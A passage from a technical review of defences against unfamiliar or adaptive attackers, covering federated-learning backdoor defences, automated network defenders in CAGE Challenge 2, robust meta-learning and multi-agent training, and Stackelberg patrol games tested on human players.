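| LMP and DBA | 11 / 18 | 70 / 76 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

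With ten classes, chance alone would produce a success rate of about 10%. The fixed combination of FLTrust and neuron clipping does nearly as well as the meta-learned defence against IPM, BFL and the two together. The meta-learned defence's advantage comes from the two rows with DBA, where it reduces the success rate to 21–28%, compared with at least 76% under either version of FLTrust. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds and report no spread, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

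The defender had trained on all these attacks or their components. Pan and colleagues call such attacks "uncertain" because the defender does not know which of them are present. They use "unknown" for attacks missing from training.

### Attacks missing from training

Li and colleagues also compared a defence trained on scripted attacks, one trained on attackers that respond to the defence through reinforcement learning, and one trained on both. The defence trained on responsive attackers adapted quickly to LMP, a scripted attack that was not in its training, and did only slightly worse than the defence trained on both. The defence trained on scripted attacks transferred poorly to a responsive attacker, adapting slowly on MNIST and failing to adapt on CIFAR-10.

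In another test on MNIST, accuracy was 86.5% against the responsive attacker from training, and 86.9% and 87.2% against two new adaptive attackers. This is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attackers than it seems, because the attacker in the 87.2% test is the training attacker with one control instead of three, so at its best it can do no more damage than the original.

Results against unfamiliar backdoors on MNIST were mixed. The response-trained defence held the BFL attack to a success rate of 1%, compared with 43% for CRFL, a fixed defence that limits the model's size and adds noise. CRFL did slightly better against the DBA attack, which succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% under the response-trained defence.

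The defence failed most clearly when the defender did not know the trigger. The defender trained on triggers from a generative model and then faced a different trigger on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. When the defender knew the trigger but not the answer the attacker wanted, the results were unstable because the defence sometimes guarded against the wrong answer.

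A likely reason is that the server cannot measure its own loss. A gradient step requires an estimate of how well the defence is working, which the server makes using its own images and simulated triggers. If the real trigger looks different, the backdoor can succeed without affecting the estimate.

Li and colleagues reconstructed approximate versions of the devices' images and of the trigger during adaptation, which reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. They blurred the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but the server must still recover some of the information that federated learning is meant to keep on the devices.

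### Neither half works alone

To find out which part of the method mattered, Li and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the rest against IPM.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training without adaptation | 61% | 13% |
| Adaptation from a random start | 41% | 38% |
| No attack, plain averaging | 90% | 71% |

With both parts, the defence reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. Without adaptation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the simulated and the real system.

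The result does not show that fixed policies fail. FLTrust, a fixed defence, reached 68% against the same attack on CIFAR-10. A meta-learned policy can be poor before it adapts, as in the earlier quadratic example, so a fair test of adaptation would compare the full method with a policy trained to work without adapting, such as the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

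The method also depends on the server's small store of real images. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 90% with 100 images to 85% with 60. It fell to 69% with 20 images, which happened to include none of two digits.

### A guarantee that depends on resemblance

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance against a new attack can differ from average performance over the training attacks. Each attack makes some histories of play more likely than others. The researchers compare two attacks by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under one attack and its probability under the other. The distance is 0 if every history is as likely under one attack as under the other, and 1 if no history can occur under both.

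One term of the limit grows with the new attack's average distance from the training attacks, and the other grows with its distance from their mixture. The theorem's guarantee therefore weakens as the new attack becomes less like the training attacks.

Attacks that look similar in one round can be far apart over a whole history. Suppose the only training attack sends harmful updates in 50% of rounds and a new one does so in 60%. The distance between them is 0.1 for a single round but about 0.85 for 200 rounds, because a count of the harmful rounds would usually reveal which attack had taken place. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round, the second term alone allows performance to fall by about 85% of the highest possible total. The theorem explains what makes transfer possible, but it may guarantee almost nothing about performance against realistic attacks.

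### Learning about an unknown attacker from scratch

Adaptation without pre-training can work in a much smaller problem. Bose and colleagues study moving target defence, in which a system keeps changing its configuration so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. Their simulated web application has four configurations, each combining one of two programming languages with one of two databases. After every step, the defender learns whether an attack succeeded and, where possible, which attacker type was responsible. It uses this record, giving more weight to recent attacks, to estimate which types attack each configuration and plan its next changes.

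In the main test, a damaging unknown type made up 15% of attackers at first, 90% between steps 330 and 660, and 15% again afterwards. The defender earned 13% more reward than a standard trial-and-error learner and 56% more than a defender that switched at random. The 13% and 56% figures depend partly on a constant reward of 200 per step that the researchers added to every result.

The test was also fairly easy for the defender, whose model already had a category for unknown attackers. One of the four configurations was immune to this attacker, so the defender only had to notice its losses and switch configurations. By contrast, the federated learning server facing an unknown trigger could not see its losses.

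Bose and colleagues also prove that for any way of switching between configurations, some adaptive attacker makes the defender's regret grow in proportion to time. Regret here is how much worse the defender does than if it had kept the best single configuration throughout, given how the attacker would have reacted to that choice.

This can happen with a simple attacker that picks the configuration the defender is least likely to start with, never attacks if the defender starts there, and attacks at every step otherwise. A defender who starts with any other configuration can never recover. Balcan and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they take the sequence of attackers as given in their benchmark.

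### Small changes to a scripted intruder

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition from 2022, has become a common test for automated network defenders. An intruder starts on a user's machine in a simulated office network of 13 machines and tries to disrupt an important server. At each step, the defender can inspect, clean or restore a machine, or set up a decoy. It receives penalty points for machines under the intruder's control, for disruption of the server and for each restoration. The two main intruders follow scripts. B-line has prior information about the network and goes straight for the server, while Meander takes over each part of the network before moving to the next.

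Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022, *Beyond CAGE*) entered six defenders, one of which came second. They then made a small change to Meander so that it could return to machines it had already taken, which the original never did. The altered version wasted turns on machines it still held but also retook machines that the defender had restored. The table gives average penalties over games of 100 steps.

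| Defender | Meander | Altered Meander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among five ensembles of policies | 19.5 | 26.8 | +38% |
| Vote among seven policies | 19.8 | 26.3 | +33% |
| One policy, trained on a series of set-ups | 18.2 | 24.7 | +35% |
| The same with a learned representation of actions | 24.3 | 27.0 | +11% |
| One policy, trained on both intruders equally often | 22.8 | 37.5 | +65% |
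| Hierarchical policy | 57.9 | 42.1 | −27% |
| Simple rule that only restores machines | 192.6 | 175.2 | −9% |

The simple rule did better against the altered intruder, which suggests that this intruder was weaker overall. But five of the six learned defenders did worse, probably because they had never encountered an intruder that came back. The drop was modest in absolute terms, at about seven points for the voting defenders, which still did far better than the simple rule.

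The hierarchical defender, which chooses an action first and then a machine, improved but still had the highest penalty of the six. Wolk and colleagues suggest that it was less closely tuned to the details of each intruder's behaviour, so changes in that behaviour did less to worsen its performance.

Misjudging the attacker's type caused a much larger failure. The competition's winner, from Cardiff University, had one specialist policy for each scripted intruder and a rule for choosing between them. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed both intruders by making them do nothing half the time. The winner then chose its B-line specialist against the slowed Meander, and its penalty rose by as much as 1,982%.

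King and colleagues trained their own defender, a single policy, on both intruders equally often. It halved its penalty against the slow B-line and did about as well as before against the slow Meander. In the original competition games, its total penalty was only 5% higher than the winner's.

King and colleagues attribute their defender's robustness to its design, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines. But their defender also has no specialists to choose between, which could also explain the result, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right. Training one policy on both intruders is not enough by itself, since Wolk and colleagues' defender of that kind had the largest percentage loss in their table. King and colleagues' defender was also robust only to some kinds of change. When they shuffled the order in which the simulator lists the machines, it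 did about as badly as random play. Two other versions, built to ignore that order, were almost unaffected.

### Intruders trained to win

A defender's success at slowing an intruder does not show how much damage a determined one could do. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained intruders to beat two CAGE defenders: the competition winner and KEEP, a later graph-based defender from King and colleagues' group. They also gave some intruders new abilities: flooding machines with traffic as a distraction, and breaking in by a stealthy method that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

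B-line and Meander never disrupted the server against either defender. The table gives the share of time steps in which the trained intruders did.

| Intruder's abilities | Competition winner | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| With stealth | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| With both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

The competition winner failed against a new strategy that used only familiar actions. KEEP withstood that strategy but not the new abilities. Its perfect record against the scripted intruders did not reveal either problem.

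The results also depended on the reward used to train the intruder. Against KEEP, the intruder with both new abilities disrupted the server in only 15% of steps when trained with the simulator's own reward, which gives little credit for progress towards the server, but in 63% when rewarded for each stage of the attack. Testing with only the simulator's reward would have made KEEP look much safer than it was.

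Retraining KEEP against the new trained intruder as well as the two old ones only slightly worsened its performance against the old ones. With both new abilities available, its penalty against the trained intruder fell from 894 to 40, while its penalties against B-line and Meander rose from 15 to 21 and from 17 to 19. If the two old intruders are equally common, retraining lowers the expected penalty once the chance of meeting the new one exceeds about 0.5%, far below the break-even probability of 77% in the account-takeover study. The threshold is lower here because one policy can handle both the old and the new intruders well.

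However, the retrained KEEP faced the same intruder it had just trained against, which was no longer unfamiliar. Potteiger and colleagues do not report training a new intruder against the retrained defender, so the near-zero figures are little evidence of what such an intruder could do.

### When the experimenters write the attackers

In all these studies, the researchers who built or retrained the defenders also wrote or chose the attackers that tested them. This matters less when a defender fails, because a single altered script can show that it relies on patterns in its training attackers' behaviour, whoever wrote the script. A success applies mainly to the attackers in the test. They were not a random sample of the attackers the defender will face, so its average over four held-out attacks does not estimate its performance against a fifth.

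Training an attacker to beat the finished defender is a stronger test than scripting another attack, because the training can find weaknesses the researchers did not anticipate. However, the damage it finds is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the actions the simulator allows. Potteiger and colleagues chose to allow a stealthy break-in and set its detection rate, so the attack is new to the defender but was anticipated by the researchers.

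Researchers can get closer to that situation by having a separate team write attackers after the defender is complete, or by training on attacks known before some date and testing on later ones. Li and colleagues' experiments include a rough version of the second test, since their scripted attacks date from 2020 or earlier and their responsive attack from 2022. The defence transferred successfully to LMP, an older attack, after training on the newer one. When it trained on the older attacks and faced the newer one, it adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10.

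## Benchmark tests of training between the average and the worst case

A defender who expects attackers outside the training list has good reason to distrust an average over that list, but training only against the worst attack in a simulator can make a policy needlessly cautious. Several training methods fall between these two approaches. Some give harder attacker types more weight in training, up to a limit. Others train a few policies with different strengths and choose among them during deployment.

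### Limits on the shift towards harder types

*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise between average-case meta-learning and Collins and colleagues' worst-case version. The compromise minimises the average loss after adaptation over the worst fraction of tasks, such as the worst tenth. This average is the conditional value-at-risk, which Xie and colleagues also use.

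In the visitor table, where professionals make up 20% of visitors, suppose the defender minimises the average loss over the worst half of visitors. Professionals cause the larger loss unless the defender checks heavily at least five times in six, so the worst half includes all of them, and they make up 40% of it. Because this is less than half, the defender checks lightly. If the defender instead averages over the worst quarter, professionals make up 80% of it, and the defender switches to the minimax mix. The switch happens at the worst 40% of visitors, where professionals make up exactly half of the group.

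This objective also limits the influence of very rare types. If only the worst tenth of visits counts, no type can have more than ten times its original weight. A saboteur who makes one visit in a billion has a weight of at most one in a hundred million and hardly affects the policy, unlike under the plain worst-case criterion. The drawback is that a developer has to simulate every sampled task to find the worst tenth, and the other nine-tenths contribute nothing to training.

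Wang and colleagues instead train a neural network to generate hard tasks. The generator starts from a simple mix, such as a uniform distribution over the settings that define a task, and reshapes it to raise the learner's loss after adaptation. It alternates with the learner, which trains on the new mix. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the new mix close to the original. In the visitor example, raising the share of professionals from 20% to 40% gives a divergence of about 0.09, and raising it to 50% gives about 0.19.

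Wang and colleagues measure the divergence in a direction that makes it infinite if the generator drops a type, so the learner keeps practising on easy types. But the measure does little to stop the generator from making remote possibilities common. Raising the saboteur's share from one visit in a billion to one in ten produces a divergence of only about 0.11, slightly more than the divergence from doubling the share of professionals. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when the mix of tasks changes, but a defender whose list includes very rare and very damaging types might prefer the worst-fraction objective.

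### Partners drawn from an adversarial prior

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) put almost no limit on the shift. Their agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and descent-ascent training moves the mix towards the partners it does worst with. The partners largely share the agent's goal and their policies stay fixed during its training, so the experiments test how well an agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour, not with someone trying to harm it.

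The tests used two definitions of "worst", the lowest score (equivalent to the largest loss) and the largest regret. The simpler test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent trained with copies of itself and nine hand-written partners, including one that always defects. The table shows its results with 512 new partners that behaved much like those nine.

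| Training mix | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, by score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Adversarial, by regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

Training by score guaranteed 3 points, the most possible with a partner who always defects. To earn all 3, an agent has to defect in every round for as long as its partner does. Two copies of that agent therefore defect throughout and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating. That difference is the regret of 9. Training by regret lowered the guaranteed score by 0.22 points and more than halved the largest regret.

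Training by score also concentrated on the partner who always defects, so the agent never learned how to treat a cooperative one. Villin and colleagues suggest that some policy could keep the 3-point guarantee and improve both the average and the regret. In this game, such a policy could improve only the average, because any policy with that guarantee has a regret of 9 when it plays a copy of itself.

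They also prove a guarantee for new partners who resemble the training ones, but it is very loose. For partners as different as those in this test, it allows the lowest score to fall by up to 11.25 points, although no score in the game can be below zero. The measured lowest score did not fall.

### Minimax-regret training and its blind spot

Minimax-regret training needs an estimate of the best achievable score in each scenario. It repeatedly makes the scenarios with the largest regret more common and trains the agent on the new mix. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in 2020 for choosing simulated training environments. Using regret keeps the scheme from choosing environments that no agent could solve.

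When training by score, Villin and colleagues avoid hopeless scenarios by assuming that with every partner, some policies score higher than others. This assumption is weak. A partner with whom the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0 satisfies it, but training would still concentrate on that partner if the agent could score 100 with everyone else.

Training to minimise the largest regret can leave some mistakes uncorrected too. Suppose the defender in the visitor example also receives couriers, whom they can recognise at the door. A light check on a courier loses 1 and a heavy one loses 3, so the regret is never more than 2. The largest regret over opportunists and professionals cannot be lower than 3, so a search for the largest regret never selects a courier. A defender who checks every courier heavily still has the smallest possible maximum regret, and further training would not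 correct the mistake.

One correction is for the defender to keep the even mix for opportunists and professionals and then minimise the largest regret over the remaining visitors, which leads to light checks for couriers. A simpler precaution is to keep drawing some scenarios at random. Villin and colleagues did this 5% of the time in their larger experiment, though their purpose was to keep every scenario's estimated score up to date.

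### Two cooks in a kitchen

That experiment used a video game in which two cooks prepare tomato soup together and each earn 20 points per delivery. The researchers trained ten partners with different attitudes to risk and to sharing rewards, trained the agent with them, and tested it with ten others. The table gives average results over two kitchens and three training runs.

| Training mix | Average, training partners | Average, new partners | Lowest score, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
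|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, by score | 267 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Adversarial, by regret | 232 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Uniform | 210 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Copies of itself only | 125 | 117 | 7 | 368 |

Uniform training optimises the average over the training partners, yet it did worse on that average than training on either adversarial mix. This could not happen if each training run had found the best policy for its objective. In one kitchen, the uniformly trained agent still scored close to zero with at least one partner at the end of training. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix made learning easier by acting like a curriculum. The result is a practical reason to use adversarial priors, but it does not show that a worst-case criterion improves the average.

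Training by regret did worse than training by score on most measures, possibly because its estimates of the best achievable scores were poor. The largest regrets with new partners, 248 and 266, differ by less than the standard error of 28 on the first figure. On a public set of test partners from the Melting Pot benchmark, training by score gave the lowest regret and the highest scores.

### Choosing the level of caution in use

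A developer who trains for a limited shift in the mix of tasks has to decide how large that shift may be. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues postpone that decision. Their method, DiAMetR, trains one meta-policy for the original training mix and others for the worst mix within progressively larger distances of it. A meta-policy trained for a large shift can handle more tasks but adapts more slowly to each.

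In use, DiAMetR picks among the meta-policies by Thompson sampling, based on the rewards each has earned on earlier tasks. The paper's objective is regret, but the algorithm trains on reward. The two agree if the best achievable reward is about the same in every task, as it may be when a robot earns a point for reaching a target.

Ajay and colleagues analyse a simplified search problem and derive a lower bound on the extra regret from preparing for the wrong amount of shift. If the shifts are small, the bound for a twofold error is about a tenth of the bound for an eightfold error. A few meta-policies, each prepared for twice the shift of the previous one, can therefore avoid the worst mismatches.

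In the experiments, simulated robots had to find hidden targets, push blocks or move through wind. In one navigation test, described in the appendix to *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the training targets were up to 0.5 units from the start and the test targets up to 0.7. The paper compares DiAMetR with three meta-learning methods that had the same amount of extra experience on the test tasks. DiAMetR matched or beat them on every mix of tasks, including the training mix, and its lead grew as the test mix moved further from the training mix. It also did better than a single meta-policy trained for either a moderate or a large shift. The paper shows these results as graphs from four runs, without exact scores.

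DiAMetR prepares for targets beyond the training range by using a model to generate new tasks. The model has a built-in assumption that the reward depends on distance from a single point, and performance fell when a general-purpose model replaced it. A defender would need similar knowledge of how new attackers could differ from familiar ones, which is much harder to get than the geometry of a target.

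### A small set of policies with different strengths

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies robots whose sensor readings an attacker can distort within a limit. Its method, PROTECTED, also chooses among policies during deployment, but these are ordinary policies without an adaptation rule. It keeps only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mix of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the visitor table, neither check is dominated, but a third check that lost 9 to each type would be. An even mix of the light and heavy checks would do at least as well against both, losing 5 to opportunists and 9 to professionals.

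Training adds one policy at a time. The algorithm searches for a new policy and an attacker against which it beats every existing policy by as much as possible. After training, PROTECTED draws a policy at the start of each episode and raises the probability of those that have earned high rewards. The learning rule is designed for attackers that can change from episode to episode, so its guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks. With five policies and 800 episodes, the guarantee allows an average regret of up to 20% of the highest possible total reward. That regret is relative to the best of the five policies, and any weakness they all share causes further loss.

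Liu and colleagues prove that a small set of policies is not always enough. In one problem with two states, two actions and H steps, a set needs at least 2^H policies to come within a quarter of a point of the best response to every attacker. For 20 steps, that is more than a million policies. However, a quarter of a point is only 1.25% of the 20 points available, so the result does not show how well a small set could do with a looser target.

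The table compares PROTECTED, using five policies, with the best of three earlier robust methods on four simulated robots. The scores are average rewards under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

| Robot | PROTECTED, no attack | Best earlier method, no attack | PROTECTED, attack | Best earlier method, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker | 6,319 | 4,178 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
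| Cheetah | 7,095 | 6,289 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

PROTECTED did better than the earlier methods both with and without an attack. But every policy in this comparison was trained to resist attacks, so the figures do not show how much reward PROTECTED loses compared with a robot trained for normal conditions.

Two of the figures under attack are also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 4,239 for the walker and 4,273 for the ant, though both tables are meant to report the median of 21 trained agents. These lower figures and their standard deviations are identical to those for the best run of an earlier method, which suggests a copying error. PROTECTED leads with either set of figures, but the lower ones would cut its lead on the walker by about half.

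Choosing among policies during use accounts for only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues applied the same learning rule to the three earlier methods' policies, the walker's reward under attack was 3,158, compared with 2,722 for the best single policy. The rest of the gain comes from the new policies. Liu and colleagues think that the earlier methods often get stuck in training, since their best runs came much closer to PROTECTED than their median runs did. On the hopper and the cheetah, the best run of an earlier method beat PROTECTED's best run.

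### Severity bands for a compromised teammate

PROTECTED's learning rule needs many episodes against an attacker to find the right policy. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) train a team to adapt within a single episode. An adversary may control one member of the team, and the others don't know which one or what the adversary wants.

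BATPAL sorts adversaries by severity, which is the damage they do to a reference team that does not defend itself, as a share of the most damage any adversary could do. Suppose the reference team normally earns 100 points and the worst possible adversary reduces this to 20. An adversary that reduces it to 70 does 30 of the possible 80 points of damage, so its severity is 0.375, in the second of four equal bands. For each band and each team member, BATPAL trains an adversary to do as much damage as it can to the current team while staying within the band. The team then maximises its average reward over the bands and the case without an adversary. BATPAL therefore applies the worst-case criterion within each band and the average-case criterion across them.

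A recurrent network estimates from the history who the adversary is and which band it belongs to, and the team members act on this estimate. Kazari and Dán prove that a policy designed for a single band has a regret of at most 20 points in the lowest band of this example and 80 in the highest. The guarantee does not cover the team's actual policy, which has to estimate the band first.

The table shows how teams performed with no attack and against ACT, an attacker that tries to minimise the team's reward. None of the defences had trained against ACT. EIR-MAPPO, a method from 2024, also estimates who the adversary is but prepares only for the worst one, so it is a version of BATPAL with a single band. The last column shows a team that trained against the attacker and knows it is there. StarCraft scores are the share of games won, and the others are scaled from 0 to 1 by the range of results.

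| Game | Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Ordinary training | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | None | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Foraging | ACT | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Spread | None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spread | ACT | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
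| StarCraft, 10 agents | None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | ACT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

BATPAL did no worse than ordinary training when there was no attack. EIR-MAPPO did much worse than ordinary training in the foraging game, though the scale exaggerates the difference. Its score of 0.59 corresponds to a reward of about 0.60, which is 19% less than BATPAL's 0.74.

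Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL often has almost no regret, even against new attacks. Its regret was that low against ACT in three of the four games. But against DYN-1, which also tries to avoid detection, BATPAL won 52% of the five-agent StarCraft games, while a team that knew the attacker won 83%.

In two of the games, BATPAL did worst against an attacker trained to beat EIR-MAPPO. In five-agent StarCraft, it won 38% of matches against that attacker and at least 55% against each of the four attackers from its own training. Its training had therefore not found the most damaging adversaries.

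#### What the belief contributes

Kazari and Dán also removed parts of BATPAL and retrained the team. When they removed the estimate of the adversary's type, the team's win rate against ACT in five-agent StarCraft fell from 72% to 33%. The network that picks actions has no memory of its own, so this version could hardly adapt to the adversary's earlier behaviour. The account-takeover and federated-learning studies did not include a test that isolated the effect of adaptation.

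A team that received the adversary's true band in training and testing had a win rate of only 34%. Kazari and Dán argue that this is because a band describes how much damage an attack does, not how it works. A varied list of attackers was not enough by itself, since replacing the bands with four fixed attackers, chosen to differ in severity and ease of detection, gave a win rate of 42%.

The number of bands can greatly affect performance. In five-agent StarCraft, the win rate against ACT was 16% with three bands instead of four, and 79% with five. In the spread game, the scores with three, four and five bands were 0.79, 0.81 and 0.89. The method provides no way to determine in advance how many bands a new problem needs.

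BATPAL also depends on most of the team remaining trustworthy. Kazari and Dán trained a version for up to three compromised members in ten-agent StarCraft. Against ACT, it won 32% of games with two compromised members and none with three. The two other methods in that test did no better.

### Training time and experience in use

The methods differ in how much extra computation they need and in how much experience they need before they work well.

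| Method | Extra training | Experience needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prior, by regret | 10 million steps per scenario to estimate the best score | None beyond the current game |
| DiAMetR | One meta-policy for each level of shift | 250 rounds of one or two episodes |
| PROTECTED | About twice the running time of earlier robust methods | Up to 800 episodes |
| BATPAL | 2.4 to 4.2 times the running time of ordinary training | Part of one episode |

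Estimating the best scores for ten partners takes 100 million steps, compared with the 40 million that Villin and colleagues allowed for training the agent itself. Training by score avoids this computation. BATPAL took 12% to 28% longer to train than RAP, the fastest of the robust methods in Kazari and Dán's comparison. RAP dates from 2020 and trains against a population of worst-case attackers. Adding a band increased BATPAL's training time less than proportionally in three of the four games.

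The amount of experience a policy needs after deployment may matter more to a defender than its training time. PROTECTED's 800 episodes are practical for a robot that repeats a short task, but an intruder may need to succeed only once. DiAMetR's 250 rounds need not be an obstacle, because each round can involve a different task. A defender who meets many attackers could use all of them to learn how far the current mix has shifted, then adapt to each new one within a round. Thompson sampling assumes the mix stays the same during those rounds, so an attacker who can influence the mix could mislead it. PROTECTED's learning rule does not need that assumption.

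## People as attackers in laboratory games and field patrols

The attackers in the simulations were programs that followed a script or maximised a reward. A person may misjudge a defence, overlook a better target or attack after observing the guards only a few times. Even a defender who knows a human attacker's type may therefore not know how that person will respond.

### Patrol schedules that attackers can study

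A security game is a Stackelberg game about protecting many targets with too few patrols, for example six airport terminals with four dog teams. The defender's random schedule sets the probability that a patrol covers each target, and the attacker, who may have learned these probabilities by watching, picks one target. If a patrol covers that target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is c times the penalty for getting caught plus (1 − c) times the reward for success. The defender also has a reward and a penalty for each target, which need not mirror the attacker's.

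Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, describe DOBSS, the program behind the patrol schedules at Los Angeles International Airport. It finds the schedule x that maximises

Σ p_θ R_θ(x, t_θ(x)).

The sum runs over the attacker types θ, and p_θ is the prior probability of each type. The target t_θ(x) has the highest expected payoff for that type, and R_θ is the defender's expected reward when the attacker strikes there. The solution is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, so DOBSS produces a fixed, average-case policy. It assumes that every attacker finds the best target and breaks ties in the defender's favor.

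The calculation is hard because each type may respond differently. If eight types each choose among eight targets, there are almost 17 million combinations of responses. DOBSS treats the types separately, so it needs only 64 yes-or-no variables, but the problem still grows quickly. With ten targets and eight types, DOBSS reached the researchers' 20-minute limit on a computer of the time.

A more cautious program, MAXIMIN, makes no assumption about how well attackers choose. For each type, it takes the defender's lowest reward across the targets the attacker could pick, then averages these rewards over the types. It uses the worst case for responses and the average case for types. Suppose one schedule guarantees −1 against a type that makes up 90% of attackers and −9 against the rest, while another guarantees −3 against both. MAXIMIN selects the first, which averages −1.8, whereas a defender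 guarding against the worst type would choose the second.

### Near-optimal choices and misperceived odds

Pita and colleagues' program, COBRA, lies between DOBSS and MAXIMIN. It assumes that an attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within a margin ε of the best one, and it maximises the defender's reward from the worst of those choices. When ε is very large, COBRA becomes MAXIMIN. All three programs average over attacker types.

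COBRA also allows for attackers who misperceive the guard schedule. Psychologists have found that people who know little about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to abandon that belief. COBRA therefore assumes that the attacker perceives a weighted average of the true schedule and an even spread of guards, with weight α on the even spread. With three guards and eight doors, an even spread covers each door 37.5% of the time. If α is 0.5, a door guarded 80% of the time appears to be guarded about 59% of the time. When both ε and α are zero, COBRA is equivalent to DOBSS.

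### Three pirates and eight doors

To test these programs, Pita and colleagues had 218 people, mostly engineering students, play 2,960 games as thieves. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the thief chose one door to rob. Participants could see both sides' payoffs. Before choosing, they saw zero, five or twenty guard placements, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. They started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point.

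The researchers compared six strategies: DOBSS, MAXIMIN, an even spread of guards and three versions of COBRA. The first version of COBRA accounted for near-optimal choices but did not use α. The second did both, lowering α as the number of observations rose, and the third kept α at its value for five observations. The margin ε was 2.5 points throughout, and 40 people played in each setting.

Each game had a single type of thief with known payoffs, so the experiment tested uncertainty about how the thief would respond, not about the thief's type. Each thief attacked only once per game, so the defender had no chance to adapt.

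The table shows results for the first of four sets of payoffs, when participants were shown the exact probabilities. Here the adjusted version of COBRA sets α to zero, which makes it the same as the unadjusted version. Ranges in the table are the limits implied by the defender's expected reward at each door and, for COBRA, by the share of people whose choices matched the program's assumptions.

| Strategy | Reward the program predicts | Reward at the worst door | People who chose as assumed | Average reward |
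|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% | −2.19 |
| COBRA, α = 0 | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% | −1.63 to −0.38 |
| COBRA, α = 0.37 | −0.30 | −5.00 | 95% | −0.33 |
| MAXIMIN | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% | −1.63 to −1.00 |
| Even spread | none | −3.67 | not applicable | −3.67 to 0.11 |

DOBSS failed because its schedule made six doors almost equally attractive, each worth about 1.4 points to the thief. The pirates would average 0.39 points if the thief chose door 7 and −4.57 if the thief chose door 8. DOBSS assumed that everyone would choose door 7, but only five of the 40 people did.

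COBRA with α = 0 reduces the cover on door 3, where the pirates lose only 1 point to a theft, from 45% to 21%. Making door 3 an easier target puts doors 1 and 8, where they would lose far more, just outside the 2.5-point margin. MAXIMIN instead guards doors 1 and 8 more than half the time, which limits the damage from any choice but uses guards on doors that few thieves may want. Against COBRA with α = 0.37, the average of −0.33 is possible only if nobody chose door 1 or door 8, even though door 1 had no guard.

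Despite its success here, COBRA is robust only to the mistakes its designers expected people to make. If an attacker chooses the door that is worst for the defender, a defender using COBRA loses 5 points, as much as with DOBSS and three times as much as with MAXIMIN.

### Significance tests and their limits

The four sets of payoffs gave different results. In the first three, small departures from the thief's best choice could greatly reduce the defender's payoff, with the largest potential loss in the first set and the smallest in the third. The fourth was zero-sum. The researchers used tests suited to choices among a few doors, and combined the first two sets where their results were similar.

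| Payoffs | Observations | Result | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sets | None | Adjusted COBRA beats DOBSS | 0.04 |
| First and second | 5, 20 or exact odds | COBRA with constant α beats every other strategy | 0.033 |
| Third | 5 or 20 | No significant difference between DOBSS and COBRA with α | – |
| Third | Exact odds | DOBSS beats every other strategy | 0.036 |
| Zero-sum | None | Adjusted COBRA leads DOBSS, but not significantly | – |
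| Zero-sum | 5 | COBRA with α beats every other strategy | 0.005 |
| Zero-sum | 20 or exact odds | Adjusted COBRA equals DOBSS; constant α does worse | – |

With no observations, adjusted COBRA also beat MAXIMIN in the second and third sets, but its lead in the first set was not significant (p = 0.098).

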